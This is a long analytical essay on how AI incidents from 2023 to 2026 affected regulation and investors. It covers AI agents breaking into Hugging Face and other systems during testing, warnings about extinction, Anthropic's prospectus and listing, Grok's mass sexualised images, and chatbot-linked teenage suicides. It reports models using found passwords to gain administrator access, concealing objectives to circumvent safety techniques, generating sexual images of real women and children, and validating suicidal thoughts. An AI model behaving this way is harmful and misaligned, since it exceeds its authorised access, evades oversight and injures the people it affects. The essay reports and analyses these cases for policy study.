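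Neither is an official ruling, and the argument is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. That model's agents ran commands on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data. Greenblatt (2026) estimates in a summary of the outside review that the model accounted for about 5% of the activity. An exemption for testing unreleased models does not obviously cover a test of a released one, even with its safeguards reduced. OpenAI did file a European report about a separate incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

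The American framework would not have helped either, because a developer could keep a dangerous prototype for its own research without showing it to the government.

### Customers and investors

The break-in gave security companies a sales opportunity. Elastic, for example, published an article matching each stage of the attack to detection rules in its own products. This is another example of protective demand, and as with Mythos, much of the benefit went to companies other than the one whose model caused the alarm.

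Forrester, a research firm that advises corporate buyers of AI on technology, warned in *An AI Security Facepalm* that business leaders could no longer regard model testing as low-risk. A company might admire a model's hacking skill and still hesitate to let the same supplier's agents into its network.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI gained or lost customers because of the attack. The company had put GPT-5.6 on general sale on July 9, two days before the attack began, so any change in its sales that month would partly reflect the launch. It also had no listed shares, so there was no daily share price to show how investors reacted.

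The attack's effect on OpenAI's research is clearer. Altman said on July 28 that it had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). In August OpenAI, which was preparing for a stock-market listing, announced that it would develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research systems (Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26. An investor might see the delay as lost time or as evidence that the next models would be formidable. No authority had ordered the pause, so OpenAI could decide when to end it.

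## Extinction warnings from inside the industry, 2023 and 2026

Unlike the break-in at Hugging Face, which had a victim and left logs that investigators could read, a warning that AI may kill everyone is a forecast that nobody can confirm with such evidence. People inside the industry publicly made such forecasts in the spring of 2023 and again in September 2026. Both times, AI companies then made voluntary promises at the White House, and investors kept putting money into AI.

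### The warnings of 2023

The open letter of March 2023 called for AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. On May 16 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable models. Two weeks later Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared that risk to pandemics and nuclear war.

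Congress created no agency. In July, seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models for dangers before release. President Biden went further with an executive order on October 30. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and to share their safety test results.

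This was a binding rule, though it is hard to know how much the extinction warnings contributed to it. The order also dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs, which other campaigners had raised. Bruce Reed, a White House aide, told the Associated Press that Biden had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. The rule only required reporting, so officials still could not stop a release, and it lasted less than 15 months. A president can issue or revoke such an order without Congress, and President Trump revoked this one on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

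Altman changed his mind too. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

Stanford University's AI Index estimated that private investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, rose about eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion. Warnings of extinction clearly did not deter investors, but there is little reason to think they attracted them either. ChatGPT, which investors could try themselves, had gained users extremely fast after its release in November 2022, and Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the open letter.

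### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on a well-known critique of language models made a different complaint in 2023. They said the open letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. If worry about extinction displaces worry about these harms, it could help the industry even without selling anything, because officials would spend their time on the wrong problem.

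Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this idea in a 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. They then asked participants how concerned they were about various dangers.

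The headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. It is weaker evidence about legislation, because Hoes and Gilardi studied members of the public, not legislators or editors. Participants saw a few headlines in a survey, which is far less exposure than weeks of news coverage, and they could express any number of concerns without having to choose among them. A congressional committee has a limited number of days for hearings, so one topic can displace another.

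### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press article *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

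Coxon's argument was more careful than that line suggests. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not accuse either company of faking it. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not decide on their own whether to develop such systems.

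Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, which means making it reliably do what people want.

Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before and reached far fewer people. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the technology blogger paddo (2026) notes that Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. The blogger attributes the difference to Coxon's colleagues, who publicly agreed with him while still employed. Their support probably helped, but so did advance work with the press. *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the posts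 appeared, which suggests an ordinary press embargo. Washington was also already nervous because of the Hugging Face break-in.

A resignation falls well outside Birkland's definition of a focusing event because it injures nobody, but politicians still reacted within a day. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *We're living in an AI twilight zone* that Senator Chris Murphy accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", while Representative Ted Lieu renewed a proposal for an AI kill switch. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who had been one of the loudest advocates of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were necessary.

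### The executives' call for a slowdown

Four days after Coxon resigned, the heads of the leading laboratories began to agree with him, at least partly. Berkowitz (2026) gives the times in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. At 10 a.m. on September 12, Amodei published an essay warning, among other things, that rogue agents might take over the internet in as little as six months. An hour later, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis endorsed the general direction that evening.

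In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He wanted outside evaluators to have permanent access to AI companies, with their own offices, badges and laptops. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The rest of the plan depended on governments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes proposals for common standards and limits on the rate of progress, followed by agreements with authoritarian countries. Amodei thought democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

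Amodei told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". They agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

David Sacks, who had opposed the May draft of Trump's executive order, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

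Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were not among the executives Berkowitz lists, and both had criticised such talk long before. Zuckerberg called doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible" in 2017, and Huang said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. A remark attributed to Huang, dismissing Coxon's posts as "outlandish", also spread online, but paddo could find no original source. Huang has an obvious interest in opposing such talk, because Nvidia sells the chips used to train models and would sell fewer if companies trained less. But Nvidia has probably earned more from AI than any other company, and Huang evidently did not think predictions of doom were good for business.

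### The Sanders and Casar bill, and the White House accord

Senator Bernie Sanders quickly cited Coxon in support of a ban on superintelligence, which he had proposed before the resignation. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that month. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. The bill had not become law by early December.

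In Kingdon's terms, Sanders was a policy entrepreneur with a proposal ready when the problem suddenly became urgent, though he lacked a majority. Some legislators begged House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session and act on AI, but on September 29 Johnson joined Trump and technology executives at the White House to present a voluntary accord.

Trump signed the accord with Amodei, Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) lists four voluntary steps. The companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", to work with an independent external auditor who would check them, and to form a board committee at each company to consider the findings. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)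 reports that they also promised to try to stop their AI tools from breaking into other systems. That promise looks like a direct response to the summer's break-ins.

| Proposal in September 2026 | Limit on AI development | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon's posts | Perhaps a temporary ban on improving models | None |
| Amodei's essay | Slower progress, but no halt to training | Voluntary at first, with government limits later |
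| Sanders and Casar's bill | A pause, and a ban on superintelligence | Binding if Congress passed it |
| White House accord | None among the reported steps | Voluntary |

A month that began with a demand to stop the race ended with an agreement about auditing. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would police one another (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But companies were already doing some of what they had promised. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the government should put "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet, thought only liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks.

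The White House had reasons to want a quick agreement. Congressional elections were five weeks away, and voters in both parties disliked the data centres that AI companies were building, which Trump backed at the same event. AI executives and investors had also been among the largest individual donors to a political committee aligned with him. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million in 2025. The donations do not show that anybody bought the accord, since Trump had preferred voluntary measures all year and had other reasons to want it.

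It is also unclear whether the accord prevented a law. Johnson might have kept the Sanders bill off the floor anyway, and the accord left open the possibility that its steps would become "laws and regulations" over time. Amodei still proposed principles for legislation in November, in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

### Were the September warnings a sales pitch?

Serazio, who regards such warnings as a sales pitch whatever the speaker's motives, thinks the pitch has become more frenzied as the economics of AI have become more precarious, because the investments pay off only if people adopt the technology almost everywhere. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) summarises, in Chinese, a discussion of a similar argument about investors among editors at TechCrunch, a technology news site. Kirsten Korosec suggested that stories of models escaping control might be an unintentional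 display of ability. Such a serious warning would normally lower a company's value, but Korosec thought AI investors might pay more for a model that seemed more dangerous.

Coxon's case doesn't fit the marketing explanation well. His statement that the warning was "not a marketing stunt" is weak evidence, since anyone would write that, but he also gave up shares in the company. According to paddo, he left Anthropic before any of them vested, so he had not yet earned the right to keep them. Anthropic (2026) had announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a stock-market listing, and he would have made money by staying quiet for a while. His critics' better point is that he had worked at Anthropic for only about four months, so he had limited experience of the company.

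Many people who warn about extinction have no AI product to promote. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Yoshua Bengio is a university professor. Both signed the extinction statement that month. Serazio could reply that their warnings advertise other people's products. That may be true, but the same would apply to any accurate warning about a powerful technology, which makes the argument much less damaging.

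The executives are harder to defend, because they gave up little by speaking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that his company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and reportedly expected to tell investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. A slowdown would help the leader if it made catching up harder. However, Musk and Altman also supported a slowdown, even though their companies would then be stuck behind Anthropic.

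Sacks had proposed judging the companies' sincerity by whether they slowed down unilaterally, which was a reasonable test. Anthropic invited the evaluators in, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's later filing that it would not pace development on its own. That seems to count against Anthropic, but an executive who sincerely believed that a careless rival would take the lead might make the same choice. The test therefore cannot distinguish an insincere executive from one who feels trapped.

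OpenAI's decision to delay going public is some evidence against the theory that extinction warnings attract investors. Altman announced on the same weekend that the company would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. If executives thought fear of extinction made investors eager, they would have had a reason not to postpone. OpenAI had other reasons for the delay, including the disruption to its research after the Hugging Face break-in, so his explanation may be incomplete.

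VandeHei and Allen also describe AI companies as panicking about public hostility before Coxon's posts made it worse, with executives worried that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the elections. Sean O'Kane of TechCrunch wrote that the summer's incidents gave the impression that companies did not fully understand what their models were doing, and did not look like carefully packaged publicity.

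None of this makes Hubinger's number reliable. Anthony Ha, another TechCrunch editor, objected, as Jones did, that the number came without evidence others could check. Jones still considers AI-assisted bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure serious risks, and fears that vague predictions of doom make people take these risks less seriously.

### How Anthropic described catastrophe to investors

Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26. People had been waiting to see how a company would describe the end of the world in a legal document. In *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), Semafor had called the possible collapse of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and tried drafting the risk-factor section.

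Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people within the company shared this concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes more specific warnings. Claude was writing a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and doing more of its research, including safety research, so a badly behaved model could undermine the work meant to control it. Models were getting better at circumventing some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives. The entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe caused by AI.

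Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to get administrator rights, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. The company found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

The length of these warnings also attracted attention. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, which had listed in June. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gives the length as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company not accused of threatening humanity, used 50,400. Much of Anthropic's section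 covers ordinary matters such as keeping staff and paying for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing.

Risk factors are weak evidence of advertising, because American law requires a company selling shares to disclose the risks that matter to investors, and shareholders can sue if it leaves one out. Lawyers therefore have a strong incentive to include anything that might go wrong. Anthropic would have found it particularly hard to omit the risk of extinction, because Amodei had publicly estimated a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

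Anthropic had more freedom in the founders' letter that accompanied the filing. The founders linked danger and capability directly, writing of AI that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", and presented Anthropic as a company founded largely to help the world get the benefits and avoid the dangers. The letter is much closer to a pitch, though the founders argue that investors should trust Anthropic with a powerful technology, not simply that the technology is frightening.

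Mowshowitz read the filing closely and concluded almost the opposite of the headlines. He thought Anthropic had played the danger down "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating control of its models as a fairly mundane problem. In his view, the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. If he is right, Anthropic did not expect fear of extinction to sell shares, because its managers and bankers had the strongest incentive to use that fear if it worked, and they toned it down instead.

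### The listing of November 19

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering ever. The shares opened at $111.50, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), which briefly made the company worth about $2 trillion. They closed that day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, leaving the company worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

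Ten weeks earlier, the head of alignment science at the same company had put the chance of human extinction above 10%. The listing is very little evidence that the warning helped sell shares, though it does show that such a warning need not prevent an enormous sale.

The first-day rise was ordinary for a new listing. Jay Ritter, an economist at the University of Florida, has found that new U.S. listings since 1980 have risen by an average of nearly 19% on their first day. Investors who bought Anthropic at the opening price lost about 13% by the close.

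Anthropic was also valued highly before September, having reached about $965 billion in a funding round by June, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Files Confidential S‑1, Opening Path to a Possible Trillion‑Dollar IPO*. At $83 a share it was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 55% more. Revenue growth can account for nearly all of that increase. *Fortune* reported in November that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up about 47% from the previous quarter and up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

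The June valuation was about 21 times what Anthropic would earn in a year at its second-quarter rate. The offer price was about 22 times the third-quarter equivalent, and part of that value was cash Anthropic had just raised. If investors had begun paying a large premium for dangerous technology in September, the multiple should have risen noticeably. A smaller effect is still possible, because revenue growth had slowed sharply, which would usually lower the multiple, and something may have kept it up. But a new flagship model or general enthusiasm for AI could have done that as easily as fear of extinction.

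Investors did pay attention to ordinary financial news. When Anthropic's third-quarter revenue became known, the company's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4%. Mowshowitz thinks the drop was small only because people already knew the company had been through a difficult period.

SpaceX is a useful comparison, although it differs from Anthropic in many ways. It raised about $75 billion in June and ended its first day of trading worth $2.1 trillion. Mills describes Anthropic as the first company in modern history to include such extreme existential warnings in a filing. If that is right, SpaceX attracted a higher valuation without them.

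### Public worry and investor appetite

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. In another Reuters/Ipsos poll, conducted from September 17 to 20, 2026, shortly after the executives' call for a slowdown, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. The two polls asked different questions, so their results cannot be used to tell whether worry had increased.

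They do show that a majority wanted slower development two months before investors made Anthropic's listing the largest in history. These facts are compatible because professional fund managers, who are not a representative sample of the public, buy most of the shares in a large listing. A fund manager who wants AI to slow down may also still buy shares in a company expected to grow.

Public worry should matter to shareholders mainly if it leads to laws that reduce profits. By November, they had seen a voluntary executive order in June and a voluntary accord in September, but no federal statute. Investors in gun makers seem to have stopped worrying about mass shootings after the shootings repeatedly failed to lead to new restrictions, and AI investors may have similarly concluded that public worry won't lead to new laws.

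## Sexualised images and chatbot suicides: harms that led to binding rules

Public worry about AI has led to some binding laws, though they pose little threat to investors in frontier models. In October 2025 California adopted rules for companion chatbots, after families sued over the suicides of their children. A European Union ban on AI systems that undress people in photographs began to apply on December 2, 2026, eleven months after users of the chatbot Grok had made such images on an enormous scale. Parents and legislators could understand both harms without knowing how powerful the software was.

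### What people did with Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is built into his social network, X. In late December 2025, xAI added an image-editing feature. Users could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to remove the person's clothes, and Grok's account would post the result publicly. Interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before.

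Their investigation for *The New York Times* used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether each image was sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over three million sexualised images from a random sample of 20,000. Its figure is higher partly because it included men and children. It found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which implies more than 23,000 in total.

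The exact total is uncertain. The group counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out, it did not look at the original photographs or the requests, so it could not tell how many people had consented. But the scale is not in serious doubt. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), a separate analysis of about 20,000 images, found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them.

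People had used Grok in similar ways before. In February 2025, according to Lawfare, Musk invited users to post their best "unhinged" sexual material from Grok, and by the middle of that year reporters had described users asking it to "remove her clothes". Those reports did not lead to a ban. The January images came closer to Birkland's idea of a focusing event, because the volume rose suddenly and everyone could see the results at the same time. Many of the women could also tell that they were victims, unlike most people whose data is stolen by hackers.

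### Investigations under laws that already existed

On January 3, Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that Grok had posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." A chatbot's post is doubtful evidence of what its maker thinks. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported that X's own safety account blamed users, warning that "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face consequences.

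On January 8, X restricted image creation to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but it also briefly made undressing strangers in images a subscription benefit. A week later, X said it would stop the Grok account from putting real people in revealing clothes for all users, including subscribers. Grok's separate app and website kept generating sexual images in private.

Governments moved quickly where they already had authority. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its records and then opened a formal case under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Britain also brought forward a law against creating such deepfakes, according to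 IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*.

Regulators found it much easier to open cases than to finish them. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October. The Commission's case was still open in December, when Vergnolle (2026) argued in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Europe should enforce its existing rules before adding more. X had filed three annual risk reports without assessing Grok, and in one of them it classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

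### How the ban entered the AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists prohibited uses of AI, and the Commission is supposed to review the list every year. The Commission missed its first deadline, in August 2025. That November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant mainly to simplify the act and delay parts of it. That bill was already going through the legislature when the scandal broke.

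Fifty-seven members of the European Parliament asked the Commission on January 15 to ban nudification apps. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) describes a coalition from the centre-right to the far left. Kim van Sparrentak, the Dutch Green who led it, argued that acting after the harm was not enough, according to CADE's *EU lawmakers urge ban on AI nudification apps after Grok controversy*. But the members leading work on the Omnibus left a ban out of their first draft, as Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* reports.

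The Commission strengthened the campaigners' position by acknowledging in a letter that existing EU law did not prohibit AI systems capable of making these images. Pressure from member states also helped. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports that France and Spain championed the ban, and that Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole package without it. Parliament backed the ban in March by 569 votes to 45, as part of its position on the Omnibus, and negotiators agreed on a text in May.

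Grok probably determined when legislators acted and which bill they used, but earlier scandals had already made the problem familiar. The Next Web writes that the ban "was never meant to be part of the Omnibus negotiations", and the 57 members cited the backlash against Grok. Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes years of scandals over small nudification apps, including one in Spain in 2023 over fake nude pictures of girls. In explaining the ban, the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the spread of such apps and does not name Grok.

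The American record supports giving the earlier campaigns some of the credit. In May 2025, months before the Grok scandal, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nudes of them campaigned for it, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. The act regulates publication but does not regulate the AI systems.

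### What the European ban leaves out

The ban bars companies from offering AI systems intended to make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. It also bars them from offering general-purpose systems that foreseeably and reproducibly make such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Faisal (2026) in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*.

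The regulation's explanatory text defines intimate images narrowly, as realistic pictures that show sexual activity or intimate parts of the body, such as genitals or bare breasts. It expressly excludes partial nudity that reveals neither. So the ban would apparently not cover a picture of an adult that Grok had edited to put her in an ordinary bikini, which a great many users had requested. (Separate rules apply to images of children.) Other laws may still cover the bikini pictures, but the narrow definition suggests that legislators did not intend to ban everything that caused the outrage in January.

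Enforcement falls mostly to national authorities. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that a week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing it. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible after the ban took effect. This partly supports Vergnolle's complaint about new rules. But the Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks applies to very large platforms, so enforcing it better would have done little about a small website that sells fake nudes.

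### The scandal probably brought Grok new users

Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* that daily downloads of the Grok app rose from around 500,000 in late December to nearly a million in early January, as news of the undressing spread. Apptopia, the research firm that supplied those figures, reports in *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) that Grok's share of daily chatbot users rose from 12% to 15.2% in a month. X's head of product announced on January 6, without mentioning the images, that the network had just had its highest engagement ever.

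But Grok had been growing quickly before the scandal. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026), citing a different Apptopia measure, puts its American market share at 1.9% in January 2025, 14% in December 2025 and 17.8% in January 2026. Nate Elliott, an analyst at Emarketer, suspected promotion on X was the main reason.

The later fall in downloads makes the scandal look more important. Monthly downloads dropped from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to another firm, AppMagic, whose figures Social Media Today took from *The Wall Street Journal*. The April figure is about 280,000 a day, well below the level of late December if the two firms count in roughly the same way. X was still promoting Grok in April, so promotion cannot easily explain the fall. By then xAI had restricted some functions to paying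 users, and the story had faded from the news. Either change could explain the decline, and both would imply that some of January's new users came because of the scandal.

If so, the scandal advertised Grok's permissiveness more than its capability. OpenAI and Google already blocked requests to undress people, though users could sometimes get around the blocks. People who followed the news learned which chatbot would comply, which is quite different from learning that a model can find flaws in an operating system.

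In February an xAI executive boasted to staff that the company's tools had generated six billion images in 30 days, six times a figure Google had published. Grok's public account posted 4.4 million images in early January, which would be less than a thousandth of that total. Most of the images were therefore made elsewhere, and nobody outside the company knows how many were sexual.

The scandal's effect on investors is unclear. xAI announced a $20 billion funding round on January 6, but it must have negotiated most of that before the scandal. SpaceX bought xAI in February at a valuation of $250 billion, but Musk controlled both companies, so the price is poor evidence of what an outsider would have paid. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites. The suspicion is unproven, but prosecutors were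 investigating the kind of motive that critics of other AI companies had only inferred.

### The teenagers' deaths and their families' lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations on Character.AI, an app where people talk to fictional characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the technology. Other families also filed lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

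The families sued largely under product liability and negligence law, which people have long used to sue over defective cars and medicines. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, declined to accept that argument so early in the case and let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the app had caused Sewell's death. That question would have been hard to answer because suicide rarely has a single cause.

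On the day the Raine lawsuit was filed, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In court it denied responsibility and argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use. X had made a similar argument about people who asked Grok for illegal pictures, but the argument is weaker when the user is a child in distress.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots for harm to children. Five days later Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, who led the hearing on the Hugging Face break-in a year later. The parents organised, told a story that nobody could dismiss as speculative, and asked for specific changes to the law, as Birkland expects victims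 to do.

### California's companion-chatbot law

State senator Steve Padilla introduced a bill, SB 243, in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued. Garcia campaigned for it, the legislature passed it with bipartisan support, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13. Since January 2026, the law has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot is an AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take measures against sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

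On the same day, Newsom vetoed a much stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or pose certain other dangers. Newsom agreed with its aim but thought it might in effect ban minors from using these products. Technology companies had lobbied hard against it. Sympathetic victims and the same news had built support for both bills, so the outcomes probably differed in good part because of what each bill would cost the industry.

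New York had adopted a narrower companion-chatbot law in its budget in May 2025, before Adam Raine's parents sued. Washington and Oregon passed their own laws in 2026. In Congress, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in October 2025 to bar AI companions for minors.

The companies made some changes before any law required them. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters by late November, which went further than SB 243. No regulator could enforce these promises, but a company facing several wrongful-death suits has a strong reason to do more than the minimum.

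### Whether the deaths advertised chatbots

There is no good evidence that the deaths attracted customers. OpenAI reported about 700 million weekly users of ChatGPT in August 2025 and 800 million in October, but use had been climbing steeply all year. Character.AI lost some of its most devoted users when it barred teenagers from its main feature.

The lawsuits showed that people could become deeply attached to a chatbot, which companies value because it keeps customers, but companies already knew this from their own usage data. Kantrowitz writes that AI companies seem to regard adult companionship as an important driver of engagement, and that OpenAI caused a wave of grief among users in February 2026 by retiring GPT-4o, the model at issue in the Raine case. A death also gives most parents a reason to keep a product away from their children.

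### Why industry could live with these rules

The two cases had much in common.

| | Sexualised images | Teenage suicides |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Women and children in altered photographs | Teenagers and their families |
| Harm | Humiliation and sexual abuse | Deaths that families blamed partly on chatbots |
| Law within reach | The AI Act's list of banned uses | Product liability and consumer protection |
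| Campaigners | Members of the European Parliament and earlier victims | Bereaved parents and children's groups |
| Remedy adopted | Safeguards, or no sale in the EU | Disclosure, reminders and a suicide-prevention procedure |
| Company's framing | Users were responsible for illegal requests | The user had broken the terms of use |

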